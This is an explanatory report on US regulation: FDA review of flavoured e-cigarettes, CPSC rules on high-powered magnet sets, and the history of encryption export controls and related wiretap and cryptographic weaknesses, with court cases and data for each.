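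An applicant must describe the product's ingredients, manufacture, labelling and health risks, and show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that smokers will switch to the product against the chance that people who don't use tobacco will start. By law, the agency "shall deny" any application that fails to show a net benefit.

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA can refuse a product because the applicant has not provided enough evidence. To ban fruit flavours with a product standard, the agency would have to propose a rule, answer public comments and defend its evidence in court. The 2009 Tobacco Control Act lists product classes that the FDA may not ban, and e-cigarettes are not among them.

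The FDA applied to flavoured products a stricter version of the test, which the courts call *comparative efficacy*. The company must show that its fruit or candy flavour helps more adult smokers switch or cut down than a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette does. The FDA reasoned that tobacco flavour attracts few teenagers, so a sweeter flavour adds risk and must also add benefit. In 2020, 84.7% of high school students who vaped used a flavoured product. In earlier data, 93.2% of young users had started with a flavoured product, compared with 52.9% of users aged 25 and over. The most convincing evidence would be a randomised trial, which assigns smokers to one flavour or the other by chance, or a cohort study, which follows the same smokers over time.

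More than 500 companies applied for FDA authorisation of over 6.5 million products. One company, JD Nova Group, accounted for about 4.5 million of them, and the FDA turned those applications away as incomplete without a scientific review. In its first wave of decisions, it refused about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants. By 5 May 2026 it had authorised 45 products, most of them tobacco-flavoured. That is about one in 144,000, though this overstates how strict the FDA was, since each flavour and strength counts as a separate product. Excluding JD Nova's products, the figure is still only about one in 44,000.

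### Did the FDA change its requirements?

The companies' main complaint was that the FDA judged their applications by a different standard from the one it had described before the deadline. In October 2018 officials said applicants would not need to run specific studies. In 2019 guidance the agency said it did not expect long-term studies, and that companies could use observational studies and reviews of existing research. On 9 July 2021, ten months after the deadline, the FDA told reviewers in an internal memorandum to treat the lack of a randomised trial or cohort study as a "fatal flaw". In a second memorandum in August, it allowed other strong evidence. It withdrew that memorandum on 25 August and announced its first refusals the next day.

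The FDA had also said that companies' marketing plans, which set out how they would keep products away from minors, were critical to an application. It then decided not to read them, "for the sake of efficiency". It did not finish its rule on what an application must contain until October 2021.

Triton and Vapetasia, which made liquids with names like "Rainbow Road" and "Killer Kustard Blueberry", challenged the FDA's refusals to approve their products. In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit ruled that the FDA had acted arbitrarily. The court called the agency's actions a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

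The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in April 2025. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, so Justice Samuel Alito first considered whether the FDA had changed its policy. He found that it had not done so on scientific evidence, because it had always asked for rigorous evidence about the particular product. The companies had offered a literature review and, in Vapetasia's case, a one-off survey. The comparison with tobacco flavours was not a surprise either, because the Act itself raises the question of whether a product presents less risk than others. The FDA had earlier said it would act first against cartridge-based devices, but Alito did not read this as a promise to spare refillable ones.

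The FDA did not dispute that it had changed its position on marketing plans. The Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether reading the plans would have made any difference.

Alito conceded that the FDA had been "feeling its way toward a final stance". A small company that read the 2019 guidance could reasonably have thought a literature review would be enough, and the ruling gives it no remedy. But the companies never had evidence that their flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. A clearer warning would have helped only those with the money and time to run a trial.

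### When approval becomes a ban

Premarket approval left tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes legally available, but it was a de facto ban on fruit and candy flavours until May 2026, because no lawful product existed in those flavours. Reason's *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes* used that term for the outcome in 2025.

Most appeals courts accepted the refusals because Congress had told the FDA to refuse products that applicants could not justify. Judges ask only whether a refusal was reasonable, and they have long deferred to the agency on such decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) notes that, according to the leading casebook, no company has ever persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal of a new drug.

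The case of Drip More, which makes liquids such as "Berry Dweebz" and "Strawberry Bubblegum", shows how heavy the burden can be. The company had records of about 650 online sales, none to a buyer under the legal age, and noted that no underage respondent to the national youth survey had named its products in four years. In *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit found this evidence insufficient, and the FDA did not have to show that any child had used the product. Teenagers often get vapes from friends, so a company's sales records would not show their use, and Drip More had not explained why its flavours would appeal to children less than other sweet flavours do.

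Judges disagree about whether the FDA needed to go through a public rulemaking before using the comparative test. In June 2026, in a case brought by VDX Distro, the Fifth Circuit rejected one version of the argument for rulemaking. The FDA Law Blog reports that the court considered the test "a balancing test, not a ban", and therefore not a product standard under the Tobacco Control Act. Eight weeks later, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the same court relied on a different statute, the general law on how agencies make rules, to throw out a group of refusals. It held that the test was a binding rule that amounted to "a de facto ban", and that the FDA should have published a draft and taken comments. The judges did not believe that the relevant facts could have been the same for more than a million refused products.

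The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion nine days earlier. Agencies may generally develop a standard by deciding individual cases unless Congress requires a rule, and the court found no such requirement in the Act. Its conclusion is the safer reading of *Wages*, where the Supreme Court wrote that the FDA "had discretion to work out the meaning" of the comparative standard while reviewing applications.

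*NicQuid* is more persuasive in calling the test a rule than in calling it a ban. The FDA approved menthol products from NJOY and Juul after both companies supplied the comparison, which suggests that the requirement was binding but that a company could meet it. But NJOY now belongs to Altria, the country's largest cigarette company. The test requires an expensive study, so for a small business mixing dozens of flavours it may amount to a ban.

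The Fifth Circuit's order does not authorise any products. The FDA may adopt the same test after taking comments, or find another way to decide the applications. But the ruling may affect companies well beyond the court's region. The Act lets companies sue in Washington or in their home circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that retailers can sue too. NicQuid, which is based outside the Fifth Circuit, was able to sue there by filing jointly with a Texas vape seller.

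### The first fruit flavours, 2026

In draft guidance in March 2026, the FDA wrote that its approach to flavours "remains unchanged". On 5 May it authorised four products from the company Glas: two menthols, a mango and a blueberry. The mango and blueberry were the first fruit flavours it had authorised.

*FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an agency memo on a three-month study in which smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. But mango and blueberry did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour, so Glas had not passed the usual test of extra benefit for adults. FDA staff waived that test because users must unlock each device and the staff expected few teenagers to vape with it.

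This follows from the FDA's original reasoning, since a product needs no added benefit to outweigh the extra risk to teenagers if a lock removes that risk. But the lock may not work if an older friend can open the device. In 2021 the FDA said it knew of no access restriction that had worked well enough. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network opposed the decision in *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress in the Fight* (2026).

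The FDA also loosened its policy on products without approval. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that new guidelines, posted in May shortly before Commissioner Marty Makary resigned, made it possible to sell more unauthorised products. Senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected the guidelines.

### Youth vaping and the illegal market

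The federal National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have vaped in the past 30 days.

| Year | High school students | Middle school students | Total number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% | more than 5 million |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% | 3.6 million |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 3.3% | 2.55 million |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 1.63 million |

In 2024, 5.9% of all students used e-cigarettes, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025). Students report their own use in the survey, so it counts illegal products as well as legal ones, and a shift to illegal sellers cannot explain the decline.

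Premarket refusals cannot explain the first large drop, because the 2020 survey ended that March, six months before companies had to apply. In the months before the survey ended, an outbreak of lung injuries, mostly linked to cannabis vapes, had frightened users, Juul had withdrawn its fruit flavours, and Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The refusals may have contributed to the later decline, but shops never stopped selling the refused flavours.

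Early in 2020 the FDA began acting against sweet-flavoured cartridges and gave disposable devices lower priority. The share of high school vapers who used disposables had already risen from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in the 2020 survey, and the policy gave vapers another reason to switch to them. The Act covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so some manufacturers avoided it by using synthetic nicotine. Congress extended the Act to nicotine from any source in 2022.

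By 2024 Elf Bar, a Chinese disposable that the FDA has never authorised, was the brand young vapers named most often. Altria has estimated that illegal disposables make up more than 60% of the American e-cigarette market. The company competes with them and has an interest in a high figure, but there is no official count to use instead.

Federal agencies seized about 3 million illegal e-cigarettes in Chicago in an operation announced in October 2024, and 4.7 million in another announced in September 2025. Official estimates put sales at about 22.7 million units a month in late 2022, so the larger seizure equalled roughly a week of national sales. The FDA can also fine shops, but the Fifth Circuit's June 2026 ruling on jury trials has made that harder in Texas and neighbouring states.

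### Smokers who switch

The case against strict approval depends on how many smokers such rules keep from switching to e-cigarettes. E-cigarettes in general help people quit smoking. In an English trial of 886 smokers, which Peter Hajek and colleagues published in 2019, 18% of those given e-cigarettes were not smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those given products such as nicotine patches and gum. Four-fifths of those who had quit with e-cigarettes were still vaping. The trial did not test whether sweet flavours work better than tobacco flavour.

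The evidence on flavours comes mostly from the manufacturers. Juul and NJOY showed that adults using their menthol products were significantly more likely to quit or cut down than those using tobacco flavour, while Glas could not show this for fruit. One three-month study cannot rule out a modest advantage for fruit flavours, but it gives little support to the claim that refusing to approve them has denied many smokers the chance to quit.

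Cigarette smoking has meanwhile kept falling among adults and high school seniors. If teenage vaping leads to smoking, or if the refusals pushed vapers back to cigarettes, neither effect was large enough to reverse the national decline.

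## High-powered magnets: a vacated rule and its return

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets safety rules for household goods, had clear power to regulate the small, strong magnets that companies sold as desk toys. In 2016 a court struck down its first rule because the agency had not justified it. Six years later the CPSC issued a broader rule based on better evidence, and the same court upheld it.

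### The hazard and the first rule

The usual product was a set of 216 magnetic balls, each 5 mm across, that buyers could build into shapes. Americans bought about 2.7 million magnet sets between 2009 and the middle of 2012. One swallowed ball does little harm, but two balls, or a ball and another piece of metal, can pull together through the walls of the bowel. The pressure cuts off the blood supply, the trapped tissue dies, and the contents of the bowel can leak into the abdomen. The symptoms look like a stomach virus, so parents and doctors may miss the cause.

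The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) cites a study of 596 patients aged 21 or under who went to 25 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019 after magnet accidents, nearly all of them ingestions. More than half were hospitalized, 46% needed a procedure such as an endoscopy or surgery, and 9.6% had complications such as a perforated bowel. (A 2025 court opinion misreports the last figure as deaths.) The CPSC knew of four American deaths since 2010. Many victims were well past the age when children put everything in their mouths. Some were using magnetic balls to imitate a piercing, and others were trying to separate them with their teeth.

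Since 2008 federal law had kept such magnets out of toys for children under 14. A loose magnet in a toy must either be too big to fit in a test cylinder 31.7 mm wide or be weak enough to pass a limit on its *flux index*:

flux index = B² × A

A magnet's flux index is the square of its strongest surface field, in kilogauss, multiplied by its cross-sectional area in square millimetres. The limit is 50, and the CPSC found that 5 mm balls typically measured between 300 and 400. A ball that size has a cross-section of about 20 square millimetres, so its surface field would have to fall from about 4 kilogauss to 1.6 to comply. Sets made that way would lose much of their appeal, which lay in the magnets' strength.

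Sellers could avoid the toy standard by marketing their sets to people aged 14 and over, so the CPSC pursued the companies directly. In May 2012 it ordered the thirteen leading distributors to report any evidence that their magnets were defective or dangerous, and by July ten had agreed to stop selling them. It filed complaints against the other three, and two later settled, leaving only Zen Magnets. Sales of magnet sets fell to fewer than 25,000 a year.

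The CPSC proposed a rule in September 2012 and made it final in October 2014. The rule applied the toy limits to any magnet set that people commonly used for entertainment, regardless of the age on the label. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2017) noted that the rule did not categorically ban the sets, but that its limits on size and strength made them impossible to sell.

### Zen Magnets v. CPSC

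Before it issues a safety standard, the CPSC must make findings on the risk of injury and on the public's need for the product. It must then conclude that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would be adequate, a requirement much like the one the EPA's asbestos ban failed to meet. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule by two votes to one. The court based its decision on the findings and did not review the weighing of costs against benefits.

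The CPSC had estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, worth $28.6 million. It used injury data from January 2009 to June 2012, before its enforcement campaign had cleared the magnets from shops. Injury reports made directly to the agency then fell from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and 2 in 2014. The agency's only explanation for using the earlier period was that it best showed how the market would work without its intervention. The majority asked why the fall would not last, since enforcement of the existing toy standard might already have solved much of the problem.

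The majority also questioned how many of the injuries involved magnet sets. Emergency room notes rarely name a product, so the CPSC had searched them for phrases such as "magnetic ball". Of the 86 reports behind its estimate, only nine definitely involved the sets. The other 77 "possibly" did, and the court remarked that "almost anything is 'possible'". The true number of injuries could therefore have been anywhere from 90 to 900 a year.

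The last defect concerned the balls' usefulness to consumers. Physicists and teachers had told the CPSC that they used the balls to demonstrate concepts such as protein structure and geometry. The agency had not examined how common these uses were or whether other products could replace the balls, and recorded only "some unknown quantity of lost utility".

Judge Robert Bacharach dissented. He wrote that nobody had objected to the choice of years during the public comment period, and that the earlier data showed what happened when sellers could flood the market. He also pointed to surveys of doctors that showed a sharp rise in injuries after the sets became popular. Later events support him on the choice of years, because injuries rose again after the rule was vacated. But the majority asked only for an explanation of that choice, which the CPSC could have given in a few paragraphs. The majority's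 complaint about the 77 uncertain reports was harder to answer.

Zen Magnets had also argued that the rule was really a ban, which the statute allows only if the agency finds that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. The majority did not decide the point. Bacharach, in dissent, replied that one could describe any performance standard as a ban on the products that fail it. He deferred to the CPSC's classification of the rule as a safety standard under the *Chevron* doctrine, which judges can no longer do.

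The ruling left the CPSC's authority intact. The court sent the rule back, did not say how many injuries would be enough to justify it, and told the agency it could gather more evidence.

### The years without a rule

New sellers soon appeared, mostly online. Strong magnets had been sold openly, then were nearly unavailable, then were sold again, so researchers could make a rough before-and-after comparison.

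Most of the studies use the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments and scales them up to national estimates. Reeves and colleagues (2020) used it in *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States* to study whether ingestions rose when the magnets returned. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, they estimated that 23,756 children were treated between 2009 and 2019, with cases rising 6.1% a year. After 2017, escalated treatment for children who had swallowed more than one magnet increased fivefold. Those are the dangerous cases, and *Algorithm-driven management of pediatric multiple magnetic foreign bodies* puts them at about a quarter of the total.

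Michael Flaherty and colleagues split the same eleven years into three periods and found that visits tracked the changes in federal rules (HealthDay, 2020). The study covered 1,421 visits, according to Boston Children's Hospital, and the rate was highest among children aged five and under. The findings agree with those of Reeves and colleagues, but both teams used the same hospital records, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent data.

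As a separate check, Middelberg, Funk and colleagues (2021) counted cases reported to American poison centres from 2008 to October 2019 in *Magnet Injuries in Children*. The table compares their annual averages with the CPSC's estimates, which leave out magnets known to come from children's toys, science kits or household goods.

| Source | Before | Magnets mostly off sale | After |
|---|---|---|---|
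| CPSC, emergency department visits | 2,300 (2010–2013) | 1,300 (2014–2016) | 2,400 (2017–2021) |
| Middelberg and colleagues, poison centre cases | 418 (2008–2011) | 281 (2012–2017) | 1,249 (2018–2019) |

Poison centre cases rose by 344%, not the 444% that Clanton reported in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, because the later figure is 444% of the earlier one. Even 344% probably overstates the change in injuries, because emergency visits in 2018 and 2019 averaged about 2,100 a year, slightly below the level before 2012. Publicity may have made parents and doctors quicker to call poison centres.

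The hospital figures are also uncertain because the sample contained only 61 to 120 relevant cases in any year, and about four-fifths of them involved an unidentified magnet. The CPSC counts 2013 as a year before the rule, although sales had collapsed in mid-2012. Moving 2013 to the middle period changes the first two averages to about 2,400 and 1,500, which is still a large drop. The rule took effect on 1 April 2015, but the Tenth Circuit suspended it that same day "until further order", according to the law firm Mintz in *Tenth Circuit Stays April 1 Effective Date of CPSC's Magnets Safety Rule* (2015). The data therefore measure the effect of taking magnets off the market, mostly through enforcement, more than the effect of the rule itself.

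That effect was partial. Sales of magnet sets fell by roughly 97%, but emergency room visits fell by about 43%. Some of the remaining visits must have come from sets already in people's homes, and others from different magnets that the records did not identify. If so, the sets accounted for roughly 1,000 of the 2,300 visits a year.

The figures for 2020 and 2021 are the least useful because research presented to the American Academy of Pediatrics linked the 2020 stay-at-home order to a rise in children swallowing objects of all kinds. But magnet cases had already risen in 2017, so the pandemic cannot explain the rebound.

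### The 2022 rule

The CPSC's commissioners voted 5–0 for a new rule in September 2022. It keeps the old strength limit, which requires any magnet small enough to fit in the cylinder to have a flux index below 50. A maker of 5 mm balls must therefore shrink them or greatly weaken them. In CPSC tests, 3 mm balls were generally over the limit. Balls of 2.5 mm were typically under it, but many sets failed because at least one ball was too strong.

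The rule covers more products than its predecessor, including jewellery and single magnets sold for amusement or stress relief. It applies only to magnets made after 21 October 2022. It exempts products sold solely to schools, researchers, professionals and industry, which deals with the court's complaint about teaching and research.

In response to the complaint about uncertain injuries, the CPSC limited its main estimate to cases from 2017 to 2021, after the first rule was vacated, in which the record pointed to a magnet set, magnet toy or jewellery. It estimated about 743 medically treated injuries a year, at a cost of $51.8 million in treatment, lost work and suffering. The agency put injuries from unidentified magnets, which cost another $167.9 million, in a separate calculation to show how large the rule's benefit might be.

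The CPSC also estimated the losses to buyers and sellers. If buyers of a $20 set would have paid $35 to $45, each would lose $15 to $25 in value once sales stopped. At an assumed 500,000 sales a year, that comes to between $7.5 million and $12.5 million. Sellers' lost profits bring the total to between $10 million and $17.5 million. The agency had asked companies for actual sales figures, but none supplied them.

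The benefit figure is calculated as if the rule would prevent every identified injury, which no rule will do. More than half of it comes from children admitted through emergency departments, and the CPSC warned that its estimate of their number might be unreliable because it rested on few cases. But at 500,000 sales a year, the rule's benefits would still cover its costs if it prevented only a third of the identified injuries.

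Opponents asked for warnings, child-resistant packaging or age limits on buyers instead. The CPSC answered that children often get loose magnets from friends, without the packaging. It added that most victims were five or older, while child-resistant packaging is designed to keep out children under five. The agency could not set age limits because the statute lets it set standards for a product's performance or warnings, but not for who may buy it.

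Three industry groups sued, but the Tenth Circuit upheld the rule in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). The judges accepted that emergency room notes would never identify every magnet, and they accepted the rough cost estimates because the companies had declined to provide better ones. The challengers objected that the data included children who had swallowed a single, harmless magnet. The court replied that hospital admissions made up $41.7 million of the $51.8 million, and that children who swallow one magnet seldom need expensive treatment.

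The groups also argued that the CPSC was unconstitutional because the president could not remove its commissioners at will. The court rejected this argument under existing precedent, although the Justice Department had switched to the challengers' side after oral argument.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because the sellers keep changing. A contractor found 69 online sellers of magnet sets in late 2018. By 2020 only nine were still selling them, and the CPSC had found 29 new sellers. The foreign sellers were mainly in China and Hong Kong, and some shipped directly to American customers. Between 2010 and May 2022 the agency carried out 20 recalls of magnet products, covering 13.8 million units, but a recall covers only one company's product, and an imitation can replace it. Under the 2022 rule, the CPSC no longer has to show that each new set is defective, only that it fails the test,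 but it still has to find the seller or stop the parcel.

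## Encryption: from export bans to notification and wiretap rules

Until January 2000, American companies generally needed a licence to send strong encryption software abroad, and the government rarely granted one for mass-market products. Two professors sued, arguing that publishing code is a form of speech. One of them won on appeal, but the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. During the 1990s, officials had also looked for other ways to keep encrypted messages readable, including a chip with a spare key and a law on wiretaps.

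### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies had relied on it for centuries, and in the Second World War the Allies gained a great deal by reading German messages scrambled on Enigma machines. The State Department therefore kept encryption on the Munitions List, its list of military goods that need an export licence. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes an official who explained that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, including armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, to hide information from the United States.

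Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the rules defined "export" to include posting a program on a website that foreigners could open, or showing it to a foreign national in the country. A printed book of code could be exported without a licence, while a floppy disk with the same code needed one.

In practice the government controlled strength mainly through key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

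number of keys = 2ⁿ, where n is the key length in bits

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would get through all of them in about 18 minutes, and on average would find the right one in half that time. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all. A million such computers would still need about 10¹⁶ years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. A longer key helps only if the encryption method has no flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the guessing.

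From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Two years later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

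### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed strong encryption that police could still read. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a chip called Clipper for telephones. It used 80-bit keys, far stronger than the export limit allowed. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique permanent key, split into two halves held by separate agencies, an arrangement called *key escrow*. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the block and listen.

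The scheme was voluntary. The government hoped that its own purchases, and permission to export Clipper phones, would make the chip the standard, but few people bought the phones. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it properly, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. A Time/CNN poll in 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the idea. The chip was also of little use against careful criminals, who could buy a different product.

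Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, then found that users could keep Clipper's encryption and defeat its police access. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to check that the block of data was genuine. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze showed that a computer could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes. The phones would then work normally, but the police would unlock only meaningless data.

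The administration kept pushing for spare keys. In December 1996, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the police to recover keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues objected that any store of spare keys would be a valuable target for thieves, and that nobody had built one at close to the necessary scale. The 56-bit limit was also out of date. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

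Key escrow failed commercially and technically, without a court ruling against it. Buyers had little reason to accept a weaker product for the benefit of the police when better ones were free.

### The 1994 wiretap law

Congress took a different approach to telephone networks, regulating their design rather than the messages they carried. Digital switches and mobile phones were making it harder for the police to tap a line, so in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out lawful wiretaps, and it authorised $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment.

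CALEA also limits what the government can demand. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Law enforcement agencies may not dictate the design of equipment or prohibit a service or feature. A phone company may therefore sell encryption for which it keeps no key. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to build in wiretap capability to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary phones, but the duty still does not cover messaging apps.

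Intruders can also use systems built for lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and may have reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Two months later the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use messaging with *end-to-end encryption*, where only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. The FBI has long complained that it cannot read such messages.

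### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a point about export rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions. Hash functions convert any input into a short output of fixed length, and Snuffle turned one into an encryption method. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, and at first it said the same of the academic paper describing the method.

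Bernstein sued and won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use *source code*, the human-readable text of a program, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that makes authors obtain a licence before publishing is a *prior restraint*, which courts accept only with strict safeguards. The export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred a case to the president, and no court could review the result.

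The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein could challenge his own treatment but could not have the whole licensing system struck down. Nelson was surely right about most users, but the question was whether the rules threatened a real body of scientific writing. Bernstein had supplied extensive expert evidence on that question, and the government had supplied none.

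Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as expression, and it left open the status of *object code*, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs. It also had little practical effect. The trial court's order against the rules was on hold during the appeal, and on 30 September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case. The rehearing order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion is not a precedent. After the rules changed, the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce anything against Bernstein.

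Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled software. He lost in the trial court, but the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that the code's function still matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for a rule. They also said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly.

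The Sixth Circuit did not apply that test. The government had rewritten the rules after oral argument, so the judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new version. *Junger* settles that source code is speech in the four states in that circuit, but neither case finally decided whether the government may require a licence to publish it. A similar argument about code arose when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, in 2022.

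### The 2000 export rules

The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January. After a one-time technical review, companies could sell encryption products with keys of any length to any non-government customer abroad. If the Bureau raised no objection, they could ship 30 days after filing a complete request. The Bureau wrote that it would use the review to classify products, not to delay or deny sales. Products that it classed as retail could go to foreign governments too, while most other sales to governments still needed a licence. Sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned.

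Source code that anyone could obtain without paying a commercial licence fee did not need a review. Its author only had to e-mail the Bureau a copy or the web address by the time of publication, and did not have to screen who downloaded it. For Bernstein and Junger, this disclosure rule replaced a licence that officials could refuse at will.

The government loosened the rules further in October 2000, when a final rule from the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the 30-day wait for sales to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) reports that from 29 March 2021 authors no longer had to send the notification e-mail for most public source code. The e-mail is still required for code that uses non-standard cryptography, which *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* describes as methods neither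 adopted by a recognised standards body nor otherwise published. The Commerce Department expected 80% fewer notification e-mails, according to JD Supra. Controls on embargoed countries and on some specialised products remain.

### Why the government gave way

Pressure to loosen the export controls came from companies, foreign competition, members of Congress and the courts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The commercial pressure started first, and the government had eased the rules for banks, hospitals and online merchants before the Ninth Circuit ruled. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 products containing encryption from 35 countries outside the United States. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that joined a brief in Bernstein's case, had forecast that the controls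 would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. More than 250 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

Free software made the controls look futile as well as expensive. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later published the source code as a book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. An Australian programmer, Eric Young, wrote a free library for encrypting web traffic that American export licensing could not restrict.

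The Bureau's 2000 rule mentions companies' worry that the EU would let its own firms export freely. The Bureau promised to respond if that happened, and it did so in the October rule. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Hewlett-Packard filed comments on the January rule.

The courts probably had the most influence on the treatment of source code. The 1996 rules covered source code by name, and the exemption appeared eight months after the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The Bureau instead credited the "open source" approach to developing software, which may be part of the explanation. But the exemption also helped the government in court, because it removed the plaintiffs' strongest complaint before any court could make a final ruling. Even without the lawsuits, the government would probably have lifted the limits on commercial products at about the same time.

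### Weak keys after the export rules

The export limits continued to cause harm long after they ended. Browsers and servers had to support the weak encryption to communicate with older software, and the code remained. In 2015, two groups of researchers showed that attackers could still use it.

The FREAK attack exploits RSA, which a server can use to agree a secret key with a browser. An RSA key depends on the product of two large primes, and an attacker who finds the primes can read the traffic. Factoring is much quicker than trying every key, so RSA keys must be far longer than 128 bits, and the 512-bit keys that the export rules had allowed were weak. In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues found that some browsers would accept an export-grade RSA key they had not requested. An attacker between the browser and the server could request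 the weak key, factor it in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so factoring it once could expose many connections. A University of Michigan scan in March 2015 found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported such keys.

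Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues found a similar weakness, called Logjam, in a different method of agreeing on keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) reports that 8.4% of the million most popular websites that used encryption accepted the export-grade version. Most of those sites relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections to about 7% of the popular sites in about a minute each. Browser makers then blocked the weak keys, 15 years after the law had stopped requiring them. The paper measures how many servers were exposed, but nobody knows how many people were attacked.

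In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, approved four methods of generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual EC. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the key, however long it is. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose Dual EC's fixed constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output.

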